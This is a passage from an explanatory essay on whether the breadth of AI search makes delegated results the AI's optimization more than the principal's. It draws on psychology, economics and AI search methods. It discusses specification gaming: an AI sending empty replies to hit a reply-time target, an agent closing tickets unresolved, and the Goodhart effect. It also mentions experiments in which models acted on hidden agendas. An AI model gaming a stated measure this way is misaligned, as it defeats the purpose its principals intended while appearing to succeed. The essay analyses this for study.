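# How the speed and breadth of AI search differ from a human delegate's, and whose optimization the result reflects

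## The argument from the scale of search

In delegation, one party, the principal, sets a task and another, the delegate, carries it out on the principal's behalf. The delegate can be an employee, a contractor or an AI system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as more than splitting a job into parts, because it also transfers authority and responsibility. Instructions are nearly always incomplete, so the delegate also has to decide whatever they leave open, which is usually called gap-filling.

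Many AI systems carry out a task by search, which means they generate possible solutions, score them and keep the best. In *When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?*, the pseudonymous forum writer StrivingForLegibility (2023) writes that solving any such optimization problem involves a search process, a metric and a domain of candidate solutions. The argument from the scale of search denies that when a person supplies the metric and a machine does the rest, the machine carries out the person's own optimization as a good employee would. A human delegate weighs a few familiar options, while an AI can compare an enormous number and return an extreme one that satisfies the instruction but defeats its purpose. On this view, the result then owes more to the machine's search than to the person's aim.

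### Human delegates as the precedent

Economists and lawyers stopped expecting instructions to be complete decades ago. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives several reasons. People cannot foresee every circumstance, thinking and drafting take effort, and courts cannot verify some of the conditions that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. Even an agreement that looks complete leaves some terms unstated. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 does not mention rot, but neither party thinks the buyer has to pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect the objectives that designers give to AI systems to be incomplete for similar reasons.

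Employment leaves even larger gaps in the instructions. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, distinguished an employment contract from a sales contract and asked what limits a rational worker and employer would put on the employer's authority. Unlike someone who buys a chair, someone who hires a carpenter for a year buys the right to give directions later, and will never give any for most of the carpenter's choices. People still call the result the employer's project, just as a new warehouse is the firm's even though the employee who set it up picked the shelving, the suppliers and the order of the work. If ownership depended on who made the most decisions, almost every project would belong to the delegate.

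The arrangement works because legal and social norms guide how delegates fill gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and does not mention a vase that later turns up in the way. The worker walks round the vase because breaking it would risk legal liability, trouble with the employer, a damaged reputation and guilt. The contract therefore in effect contains an unwritten term. *Law Informs Code* (2022) makes the same point about legal drafting, where standards such as "reasonable" often fill the gaps.

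There is precedent for treating an outcome as the principal's doing even when the principal's instruction was incomplete and a delegate settled most of the details. Some users of AI already hesitate to extend this precedent to AI delegates. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write two specifications for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. The participants gave the colleague a goal and room to explore, but gave the AI step-by-step instructions and compulsory check-ins because they expected it to follow instructions literally and miss their intent. Nobody carried out the specifications, so the study records what the participants believed about AI delegates but doesn't test whether they were right.

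### A director, a clerk and a million procedures

In a hypothetical case, the director of a city housing office wants more applicants to get a reply within two days. A delegate will rank solutions by this stated objective. The director also wants each reply to answer the applicant's question, but she leaves this out because it seems obvious.

She gives the task to a clerk, who thinks it over for an afternoon and comes up with three candidates, or possible solutions: hire temporary staff, write templates for common questions, or reorder the queue so that short cases go first. The clerk picks the templates. More replies go out on time and applicants are better off.

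Now she gives the same task to an AI system. It generates a million procedures and runs each on a simulation of last year's applications. A verifier, meaning the test or model that scores the procedures, counts the replies that arrive within two days. The winning procedure scores 100 percent by immediately sending every applicant an automatic reply that contains no information.

The two delegates differ in breadth, meaning how many candidates they compare before choosing one and how varied those candidates are. They also differ in speed, the number of candidates they generate, compare or act on per unit of time. The clerk could also have compared a million candidates, given several lifetimes. A less obvious difference is in the proposal distribution, which is how likely a delegate is to come up with each possible candidate. Nearly all the candidates the clerk comes up with are things that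 offices have done before, and almost none are empty messages.

Drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score is known as best-of-N. N is a crude measure of selection pressure, or how strongly a choice favours high scores on the stated objective. It is three for the clerk and a million for the machine. The outcome is an example of a Goodhart effect, in which the link between a measure and what it stands for weakens or reverses once people or machines choose by the measure. More replies on time meant better-served applicants among the clerk's three options, but no longer did among the highest-scoring of the machine's million.

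The example is plausible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" that closes them unresolved. But finding this shortcut doesn't require a vast search, since a tired support worker could easily think of it. The same might be true of the clerk and the empty replies, and that possibility complicates the argument considerably.

### The argument in steps

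In full, the argument runs:

1. Human delegates consider few options.
2. AI search considers vastly more.
3. Choosing from more candidates means stronger selection on the stated objective.
4. Where the stated objective has gaps, strong selection favours extreme solutions.
5. The principal would not have anticipated those solutions.
6. So human delegation is a poor precedent for delegation to AI.
7. So the result reflects the AI's optimization more than the principal's.

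*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer 2016), a legal paper mainly about liability, states the contrast in the first two steps. It starts from Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people short of time and mental capacity settle for a satisfactory option instead of the best one. A computer can go through many more possibilities in the same time, including ones that no human has considered. In a small enough world, such as Connect Four, it may even find the optimum. Scherer adds that AI systems are not inherently bound by the rules of thumb and conventional wisdom that most human decision-makers rely on, so they may also return solutions that people "considered and rejected in favor of more intuitively appealing options."

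Scherer treats two differences between AI and human search as one. AI goes through more possibilities, which is a difference in breadth. It also lacks the conventional wisdom, which affects which candidates it considers and how it rates them. Scherer's main example fits the second difference better. C-Path, a machine-learning program for cancer pathology, found that features of the stroma (the supportive tissue around a tumour) predicted the course of breast cancer better than features of the cancer cells did. That went against prevailing medical thought. Yet pathologists had already suspected that the stroma might help with prognosis, so the surprise was how well its features predicted the course of the disease.

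The security researcher Bruce Schneier puts the contrast more bluntly in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), writing that AIs "look at more types of solutions than us." The word "types" matters because a million variants of one template letter would make a large search with hardly any breadth, and would put the director in little danger. Schneier's examples are of different types of solution. In one, a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things learned to drive backwards, because it had no bump sensors at the rear. In the longer report behind the essay, quoted in Route Fifty's *When artificial intelligence learns to attack us* (2021), Schneier calls the change that AI brings to hacking "a difference in kind."

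Scherer and Schneier both argue from striking cases, which show that something can happen but not how often. The same limit applies to the fullest recent collection, *AI Finds A Way*, in which Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gather 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. They conclude that machine-learning methods often deliver "what you asked for but not what you wanted." They also argue that foundation models, the large models trained on internet-scale data, have not solved the problem and can make it worse. So the pattern Scherer and Schneier described did not disappear with the older systems they had in mind.

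Breadth of search alone does not establish step 4, on extreme solutions. If the AI picked at random from everything that counts as a reply, most of its picks might be tolerable. Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation* (2016), argues that the highest-scoring solution is systematically unlike a random one. He draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. In the housing office, the content of the reply is unconstrained. Writing it takes time, which lowers the score, so the search reduces the content to nothing. Telling the machine to settle for "good enough" would not reliably help, since empty replies also meet a 90 percent target. Yudkowsky presents the tendency as a hypothesis about most objectives that people might write down, and supports it with thought experiments.

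The nearest thing to the whole argument in one place is a companion article, *Unforeseen maximum*. In simplified form, let U be the stated objective and V what the principal actually values. The principal looks over a small set of options and finds that X has the highest U among them and a good V as well, and so concludes that maximizing U is a fine idea. The AI searches a larger set that contains X and also some X′, with

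U(X′) > U(X) but V(X′) < V(X).

The article's example is a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the best goal for an AI was to achieve gains in compressing sensory data. He expected this goal to produce art and science. Yudkowsky replied that a device that encrypts a monotonous stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key would score far higher than art or science.

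*Unforeseen maximum* also suggests that people miss X′ because they look for good, normal ways to reach a goal, so bad and weird ones don't come to mind. If that is right, step 5 depends as much on which options the principal tends to think of as on how many she reviews. The director could list fifty or five hundred ideas without listing the empty message, because all of them would be ideas for helping applicants.

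Unanticipated solutions can be good ones. Dharna and colleagues recount Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Players learn to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo's objective was to win at Go, which was exactly what its makers wanted, so its search served their purpose even though nobody could anticipate it.

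### Breadth and three other differences

Scherer and Schneier mention or imply other differences between human and AI delegates, whose effects are easy to mistake for effects of the breadth of AI search. A human delegate shares context with the principal. The clerk, for example, knows that people write to a housing office because they need an answer. A human delegate also has norms, which count against some options however well they score. And even an AI system's programmers often cannot see how it reached a result.

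Schneier explains that some solutions subvert the designers' intent because AI lacks the context, norms and values that humans share and take for granted. He does not blame these worst outcomes on breadth. In his essay, the remark about more types of solutions leads into the problem of opacity. An AI could also have full context but no norms. Scherer quotes the warning that an AI "could know exactly what we meant" and be indifferent to it.

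In the housing office example, changing one thing at a time helps separate the effect of a wide search from the effect of missing norms. Suppose a delegate with no norms compares only three options (N = 3), one of which is the empty reply. It picks the empty reply. Similarly, the robot in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's vase example follows the one path it learned in training and breaks a vase that happens to stand there, without any wide search. The human carrier spares the vase because of the unwritten term in the contract, however many routes she considered.

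Then suppose a search over a million procedures rejects any that leave applicants without an answer. This rules out the empty message. The winner may be something odd and excellent, or it may be a message that passes the check for "an answer" by quoting the applicant's own form back. Yudkowsky expects that when one extreme solution is excluded, the next maximum is likely to be at another extreme. Searching more broadly seems to make each remaining gap in an instruction more likely to decide the outcome, although it does not create those gaps.

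Opacity matters less here than one might expect. It makes a bad choice harder to catch, but it does not explain why the search arrived at that choice. A rule that sends an empty message on receipt is a single line, and the director would see at once what is wrong with it if she looked.

Interests also complicate the comparison, because a human delegate may have a reason to game the measure that an AI lacks. StrivingForLegibility recalls the story of the cobra bounty, in which people paid for dead cobras began to breed them. They did so because they wanted the money, and they didn't need to search over a million schemes. Tomašev and colleagues write that most present-day AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though they note experiments in which models have acted on one. A fair comparison would therefore set the AI beside a clerk with nothing to gain from gaming the measure. *A Decision-Theoretic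 Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) formally separates such factors, making the decision to delegate depend on the delegate's beliefs, its values and its "reach," the kinds of problem it can access and solve. Under this approach, delegating every possible problem requires near-perfect alignment of values, but delegating a particular kind of problem can be rational even with a moderate mismatch.

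### From a poor precedent to a different optimizer

The economist Robin Hanson raises a serious objection to step 6, the claim that human delegation is a poor precedent. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* points out that the large literature on delegation "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic," other things equal, and that its models typically assume perfectly rational delegates. In theory, then, economists have already studied delegates who overlook nothing, which is a good reason to doubt that breadth alone makes the precedent a poor one. But these models usually also give the principal a full list of what the delegate might do, and the problem in the housing office is that the director's list did not include the empty reply.

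Step 7 does not follow from step 6, even if step 6 is right. Losing the precedent for a belief leaves the belief unsupported but does not make it false. For example, a statistician who fits a line to data uses a procedure that in effect searches infinitely many lines. No clerk ever worked that way, yet nobody concludes that the line reflects the software's optimization more than the statistician's.

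That objective has no gap. The case is harder when the principal leaves a gap in the objective and wants a surprise. Scherer observes that designers have an economic incentive to build systems that produce unexpected solutions, so they may well have intended the capacity for unforeseen actions without intending any particular one. A director who turned to the machine because her office had run out of ideas could say the same. If it returned a procedure that no clerk would have found, and applicants benefited, human delegation would be a poor guide to how the procedure was found, but she would still have some claim to it as the outcome of her own project.

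Step 7 follows from step 6 only with a further premise about what makes an optimization someone's. If setting the objective is enough, even the empty replies are the director's. If the result must be one she would endorse, the replies are not hers, but it is still unclear whether they are the machine's, since it maximized a measure she wrote. The phrase "more than" in step 7 also requires some way of weighing the two contributions against each other.

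## How many options a human delegate considers

The argument from the scale of search begins with the claim that human delegates consider few options. Psychologists have tested this mostly on athletes and chess players, who usually come up with two or three options and seldom more than four. But those options are far from a random sample of the ones a person could have considered, which complicates any comparison with a machine. Organizations also sometimes search much more widely than any of their members.

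### When people stop looking

Scherer contrasts people with computers using Simon's idea of satisficing, a rule for when to stop searching. A person starts with a standard that an option has to meet, called an aspiration level, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it, without ranking the whole set. If the search goes on for a long while without success, people tend to lower the standard.

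The number of options a person examines when satisficing depends on how common acceptable options are and how early they turn up. If one option in three meets the standard and options turn up in random order, a person will examine three on average. If only one in a thousand meets it, the average is a thousand. A clerk with an easy target would stop early, while one who had to halve the housing office's costs without slowing any replies might still be looking months later. So a satisficing search should be short only if the standard is low, if people soon lower it, or if good options tend to come first.

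Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, proposed that good options do come first when the task is familiar. Their "take the first" heuristic, or rule of thumb, covers situations in which nobody hands the decision-maker a list. It has three steps:

1. Options come to mind roughly in order of quality, with the best first.
2. The person stops after two or three.
3. They choose one of the earliest, usually the very first.

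Johnson and Raab explain the order by how memory works. Practice strengthens the link between a type of situation and the actions that suit it, and the actions with the strongest links come to mind first. Each action then calls up similar ones that are less strongly linked to the situation. If this is right, an experienced person who keeps thinking of options will mostly come up with worse ones.

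### Counting the options

Johnson and Raab tested the heuristic on 85 teenage handball players from Germany and Brazil. The players watched 31 clips of attacks, each of which froze while someone had the ball. They named the first action that came to mind, then any others that seemed appropriate, and finally the one they thought best. On average they named 2.3 options per clip, and they chose their first idea 60 percent of the time. Handball experts rated the earlier options higher than the later ones.

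Children behave much the same way. Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues (2017), in *The ecological rationality of children's option generation and decision making*, showed 18 football scenes to 97 boys aged 6 to 13 from a professional academy in Germany. When the picture froze, each boy marked on a tablet up to six things the player with the ball could do next, then picked the best. The boys produced 2.21 options on average and picked their first one 74 percent of the time. They would have picked it about 45 percent of the time if they had chosen at random among their own options.

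The boys had 7.5 seconds for half of the scenes and 30 seconds for the rest. Quadrupling the time raised the average number of options only from 1.84 to 2.59, so a shortage of time can't be the only reason people think of so few. The extra time didn't improve their final decisions either, which averaged 4.75 on the coaches' ten-point scale with 7.5 seconds and 4.16 with 30 seconds.

Those quality scores measure how well the boys' ideas matched conventional football thinking. Two coaches had separately listed and rated options for every scene, and Musculus and colleagues gave zero to any option that was not on both lists, so even a brilliant idea would have scored nothing if neither coach had thought of it. Each coach produced 52 options across the 18 scenes, and 42 of them were the same. So when a delegate and a principal have learned the same trade, the delegate's short list may be very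 close to the one the principal would have written.

More skilled people do not consistently generate more or fewer options. Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, followed handball players for two years and found that experts, near-experts and non-experts generated the same number on average. The groups differed in the quality of their first ideas and final choices.

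In chess, stronger players seem to list slightly more options than weaker ones. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, gave 34 players four positions. They had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates and four minutes to settle on a final choice. Masters listed 3.58 candidates on average, the middle group 3.04 and the weakest group 2.75. These differences were not statistically significant, but the researchers had predicted the opposite order. The masters' first candidate was better than their second and third, and four more minutes of thought did not improve their play.

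Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 mostly weaker players. These players produced 2.2 options on average, and the stronger ones again tended to list more. But they kept their first move only 37.3 percent of the time, and it was not reliably better than their later ones. Take-the-first therefore seems to be a fair description only of skilled people in familiar situations.

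Despite these disagreements, the counts are all low. Group averages run from about two to just over three and a half, in chess positions that typically allow thirty or more legal moves. These counts understate how much players search, because someone who lists two moves may have worked through dozens of continuations of each. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied chess thinking in the 1940s, attributed the best players' advantage to a quicker understanding of the position rather than to more search. Medvegy and colleagues report his finding that a world champion understood a position better after five seconds than a candidate master did after 15 minutes.

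### Where the few options come from

Take-the-first doesn't explain why some options come to mind and others never do. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues proposed a two-stage account and tested it in nine experiments with 3,972 people. In the first stage, options come to mind because they have been good in the past. The mind keeps a rough average of how well each option has turned out, which psychologists call a cached value. In the second stage, people work out how good each of these few options would be in the present case and choose on that basis.

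A simulation shows why this division of labour makes sense. It has 1,000 possible actions and a budget of 1,025 units of time. Working out how good an action would be right now takes one unit, and carrying it out takes 25. Someone who evaluates all 1,000 actions has time to carry out only the best one, while someone who acts purely on habit can carry out 41 without evaluating any. When past value was an imperfect guide to present value, the best results came from evaluating between 2 and 12 actions, picked by their past value.

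This result depends on how long evaluation takes. If evaluating a candidate took a thousandth of a unit, checking all 1,000 would take one unit, and the same budget would allow 39 perfect actions. Considering only a few options makes sense when evaluation is slow, but a delegate that evaluates quickly has much less reason to do it.

To separate a food's past value from its present value, Morris and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. The participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner and then listed everything that had come to mind, usually two to four dishes. They rated 66 percent of these dishes as better than average in general, but only 49 percent as better than average for someone with a sore mouth. Of the dishes they chose, 85 percent were better than average for a sore mouth, so people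 thought of food they generally liked and then picked from it what suited the occasion.

In a second version, which is closer to delegation, participants had to cook for a friend on crutches who had an allergy and some dislikes, and they would not eat the food themselves. Their own general liking for a dish still predicted whether it came to mind, about three times as strongly as its suitability for the friend did. They then chose among the dishes based on suitability. If delegates at work think the same way, the options they consider for a principal come largely from their own history, and the principal's wishes matter mostly when they choose among those options.

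In the dinner experiments, nobody knows the full set of dishes a person might have thought of, so Morris and colleagues ran others with the twelve months of the year. Participants first learned how many points each month was worth. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and the points were irrelevant to this task. Months worth more points still came to mind more often, but had no detectable advantage in the final choice. The effect was small, and it disappeared when the months lost people points instead of earning them. The two-stage account therefore has good support as a description of which options people tend to think of, but it is far from predicting any one person's list.

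These experiments measure past value, not social norms. Norms probably work partly through past value, since an act that has brought a person trouble or shame will have a low past value for them. Some direct evidence comes from *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017), which found that people were more inclined to call immoral acts impossible when they had to answer quickly. People are unlikely to weigh an option that seems impossible to them.

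The number of options a delegate considers is separate from the proposal distribution, which is how likely she is to think of each option. Suppose one in 10,000 of the housing clerk's ideas would satisfy the director's instruction but defeat its purpose. If she has three ideas, the chance that at least one is of this kind is about 0.03 percent. For another delegate who also has three ideas, but for whom the figure is one in 100, the chance is about 3 percent. The clerk would need around 300 ideas to run the same risk. (This treats each idea as an independent draw, which human ideas are not.) Someone who sees only that the clerk's lists are safe cannot tell whether that is because they are short or because she rarely thinks of such ideas.

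### From the pitch to the office

These experiments are better evidence about what one person thinks of unaided than about what an employee eventually compares. The boys in the football study and the chess players worked alone, from memory, for seconds or minutes, in games with fixed rules. An employee may have weeks, and can consult colleagues, old files and competitors. In 2026 she can also ask a chatbot for forty ideas, in which case many of the options she considers are ones the model tends to suggest.

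Studies of people at work still suggest that they consider few options, at least in some jobs. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that they rarely compared options side by side. They recognized the type of fire, thought of the usual response and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan or moved on to another option. This is a form of satisficing in which the first option considered is already very good. Klein relied on the commanders' memories, though, and they might have forgotten options they dismissed in half a second.

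Fire commanders have almost no time to decide, so we may not learn much about office work from their short lists. Managers often have months. In his studies of organizational decisions, the management researcher Paul Nutt found that they commonly seized on a ready-made idea early and put their effort into developing it instead of looking for alternatives. The boys, too, produced less than one extra option in four times the time. Together, these findings suggest that people do not automatically use spare time to look for more options.

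The first stage of the two-stage account probably carries over best from the laboratory. A housing clerk with ten years' experience has learned which procedures work, and there is no obvious reason her memory would work differently from a cook's. The exact counts carry over less well. She might consider five or ten options instead of two or three once she has asked her colleagues, but five colleagues from the same office may add little. Together, the two football coaches would have produced only 62 different options, compared with 52 for one coach alone.

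### Human delegates who search widely

Some human delegates compare many candidates. A tax planner may work through combinations of legal form, country and financing. Four legal forms, ten countries and five ways of financing make 200 structures, although an experienced planner will dismiss most of them at a glance. Energy traders look for bids that exploit a market's payment rules. In 2013 the US energy regulator, FERC, concluded that a JPMorgan subsidiary had used twelve manipulative bidding strategies to profit from power plants that were usually too expensive to run. The company settled for $410 million without admitting the violations. The traders may have considered many more strategies than the twelve they used.

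In both cases someone satisfies a written rule but defeats its purpose, which resembles the outcome that worries people about AI. But the tax planner's client and the trader's employer may get exactly what they want, while the legislature or market operator that wrote the rule loses out. These cases therefore count against the claim that human delegates consider few options, but they are weaker evidence that a wide search turns a delegate's work against the person who asked for it.

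A principal who delegates to a crowd, as in an open contest, can get a wide search even if each person considers few options. In the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009 and offered a million dollars for better predictions of film ratings, about 5,200 teams submitted some 44,000 valid entries. That is between eight and nine per team, although the teams no doubt tried many more versions privately. The 92 chess players tested by Raab and colleagues each produced about two moves per position, but as a group they put forward between 11 and 19 different best moves for each one.

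Financial analysts can consider thousands of options because they use computers. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999) tested 7,846 trading rules on about a century of Dow Jones prices. Of these, 2,049 were moving-average rules, which tell a trader to buy when a recent average price rises above a longer-term one. They started from 15 averaging periods, which gave 15 rules comparing the current price with each average and 105 comparing the averages in pairs, for a total of 120.

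Each of the 120 rules then has 16 variants. Eight change how far apart the two prices must be before the trader acts, four change how long the signal must last, and four change how long the trader holds the position. Including the originals, that makes 120 × 17 = 2,040 rules, and nine more from earlier research bring the total to 2,049. A person only had to think of one basic rule and a handful of settings, from which a computer generated the variations.

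All 7,846 rules belong to five families. The housing clerk's three candidates (temporary staff, templates and a reordered queue) were three different kinds of idea, so the analysts' search was much larger than hers but not much more varied. The number of rules still created a risk, because the best of thousands of worthless rules can look profitable by luck. Sullivan, Timmermann and White set out to correct for this problem.

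One person thinking unaided tends to consider few options, but this isn't true of human delegates in general. Firms have delegated wide searches to analysts with computers for decades. It would be fairer to say that people generate few kinds of option, and that anyone who wants many candidates needs a crowd or a machine.

### What economists expect to go wrong

In economists' models of delegated search, a principal asks a delegate to look for options and bring one back. The usual worry is that the delegate will propose what suits the delegate. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study a principal who can check the proposed project but does not know which others were available. She can control the choice only by deciding in advance which kinds of project to permit. A strict rule excludes projects that mainly benefit the delegate, but it can also exclude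 the only decent project the delegate has found.

The other worry is that the delegate will not look hard enough. Search takes effort, and delegates who expect the principal to forbid most of what they find have little reason to search. In one version of Armstrong and Vickers's model, the delegate's effort affects how many projects turn up. The principal generally wants to encourage more search, so she has a reason to be more permissive.

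Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) show in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* that, under fairly general conditions, a principal who accepts only proposals above a suitable threshold can expect at least half of what she would have got by searching herself, however different the delegate's tastes are. This is reassuring about wide search, because the guarantee does not get worse as the number of candidates grows.

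The housing director is protected by her threshold for rejecting procedures. Suppose a procedure's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and she rejects everything below 50. The clerk's preferences are the exact opposite of hers, so he proposes the worst procedure for her that will pass. If he has found three candidates and at least one passes, his proposal is worth about 70 to her on average. If he has found a million, it is worth barely more than 50. The wider search hurts her, but she never accepts a procedure worth less than 50.

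The threshold works because the director can tell what a proposal is worth to her. In the original housing case she could not rely on that, because the only measure was whether a reply went out within two days. An empty reply sent on time passes any threshold she sets on that measure, and nothing in the model stops a wider search from finding one. Economists who assume that the principal can recognize a bad proposal therefore leave out the danger that the argument about AI depends on.

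Excessive search is a more natural worry in models where the principal sees only favourable evidence. In *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a researcher who has an interest in the outcome and can select what an evaluator sees from a larger body of data. They find that an evaluator who knows about the selection and allows for it can lose or gain from it, depending on how the noise in the data is distributed. An evaluator who mistakes the selected results for ordinary ones makes no such allowance, and so is not protected by it.

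## How many candidates an AI system searches

Chess programs consider far more options than people do, but a chatbot that answers a question once may consider no more than a person. The difference depends mostly on how much work it takes to produce and check one candidate, as the simulation by Morris and colleagues suggested.

### Four kinds of search

Programs that play board games search a tree of possible moves that starts at the current position and branches at every legal move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. A neural network then estimates who is winning there, and the program uses the estimate to update its scores for the moves that led to that position. After repeating this process thousands of times, it plays the move it has tried most often. In its matches against Stockfish, then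 one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won clearly, so how well a program directs its search can matter more than how many positions it examines.

A chess engine searches positions to compare candidate moves. Stockfish chooses among the thirty or so legal moves, about ten times as many as human players write down, but the difference in how many continuations it checks after each move is much larger. Checking continuations can lead an AI system to moves that people would hardly ever propose. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play Move 37 at about one in 10,000. It played the move because the continuations kept turning out well.

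Language models allow a simpler kind of search. A model builds its answer one word or word fragment at a time, usually picking each at random from the likely options, so the same question can get a different answer every time. Repeated sampling, a form of best-of-N, means asking the question many times and having a verifier pick the best answer. DeepMind's AlphaCode, which wrote programs for coding competitions in 2022, generated up to a million programs for a single problem. It discarded about 99 percent of them because they failed the example tests, grouped the rest by what they did, and submitted ten. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues generated up to 10,000 answers per problem. On a set of real software bugs, the share that a model fixed at least once rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250.

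The counts are far lower on the hardest problems of 2026, because one attempt can last for days. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or liked. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures, and the other models resolved none.

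Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, some of them with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it resolved five of the 68 and used over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Another 56 conjectures got between two and five completed attempts each, 172 in all, and none succeeded. At $300 an attempt, a best-of-a-million search on one such problem would cost $300 million, which almost no one could afford. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, also has a separate set of open problems. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four runs per problem in that set and can write up to a million tokens in each. N is therefore four, although a model can try and drop many ideas within a million tokens.

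Such figures are rarely available. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that people who announce AI solutions to open problems often leave out how many attempts they made. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about their experiments. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs, but a list of solutions does not show how many candidates were tried to find each one.

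Evolutionary search builds new candidates from the best earlier ones. FunSearch, which DeepMind presented in 2023, used this method to write short programs for several tasks. One task was to construct large cap sets, sets of points in a grid with no three in a line. FunSearch showed a language model a couple of the better programs so far and had it write a new one. A verifier ran the new program, measured the cap set and stored the program as a possible example for later rounds. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, when the largest known had 496. It needed on the order of a million programs, while its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, can work with thousands.

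The number of programs is a poor measure of their variety, since every program descends from earlier ones. FunSearch's designers kept several separate populations of programs and regularly wiped out the weaker half of those populations, so that the search would not get stuck on one family of programs.

The fourth kind of search uses many agents at the same time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the AI company Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, which a busy person could match, and together they made more than 370 a second. These figures measure speed but not breadth, because the agents were doing many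 different jobs rather than comparing 30,000 options for the same one.

Agents that work on the same problem come closer to a search. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent of it in a week. But nine is the size of an ordinary team, and if the researchers worked normal hours, the agents worked about ten times as many hours in total. The result therefore doesn't show whether the agents did better because they tried more ideas.

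### A single answer

Most everyday requests to a chatbot involve no such search. The housing director types her question, gets one answer and uses it. Nothing scores alternative replies against her objective. At each step, the model calculates probabilities for many thousands of possible next tokens, which could combine into an astronomical number of replies, but it writes out only one.

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, in which they may try one approach, find a fault and switch to another. For an ordinary request, they probably compare only a handful of options this way, as the clerk did in an afternoon of thinking. A 72-hour run leaves time to compare far more.

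So an AI delegate may search less widely than the clerk when it answers. If it did and still gave the empty reply, the breadth of its search could not be the reason. The reason would be the model's inclination to propose such a reply, which depends largely on its training.

### Training as an earlier search

The first stage of training adjusts billions of a model's internal numbers in small steps to make it better at predicting text. This is optimization, but it does not compare finished candidates. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, is closer to the kind of search in the argument. The model writes several answers to the same question, a verifier scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

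R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, gives an idea of the scale. Each step of its reinforcement learning used 32 questions and 16 answers to each, and there were 10,400 steps. That makes

10,400 × 32 × 16 ≈ 5.3 million

scored answers. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games of Go against itself in training. Afterwards its network could pick moves without looking ahead at all, and still played nearly as well as the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Much of what the search had found during training had become habit.

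Experienced handball players and the housing clerk also have habits of this kind, but R1-Zero has been through far more trials. Real applicants and managers responded to the clerk's ideas, while R1-Zero's answers were scored mainly by automatic checks on mathematics, programming and similar problems.

The five million training trials covered many different questions, none about housing applicants, and only 16 answers competed at a time, so the trials were not a search over five million ways to meet the director's target. If a model like this proposed the empty reply, a likely explanation would be that its training had rewarded answers that pass a check in the easiest way, and that the habit carried over. Training could have selected for that habit very strongly, but it would have done so using the developer's measure, long before the director wrote hers.

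The number of trials can also overstate how much a model explored in training. *PRISM* (2026) points out that once a model's trial answers become alike, reinforcement learning keeps scoring variants of the same solution and progress stalls.

### Many samples, few ideas

Language models repeat themselves in ordinary use as well. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and drew 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored the similarity of every pair of answers on a scale where identical texts score 1 and answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Switching models added limited variety, because answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page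 about success and wealth, two versions of the model Qwen gave exactly the same one.

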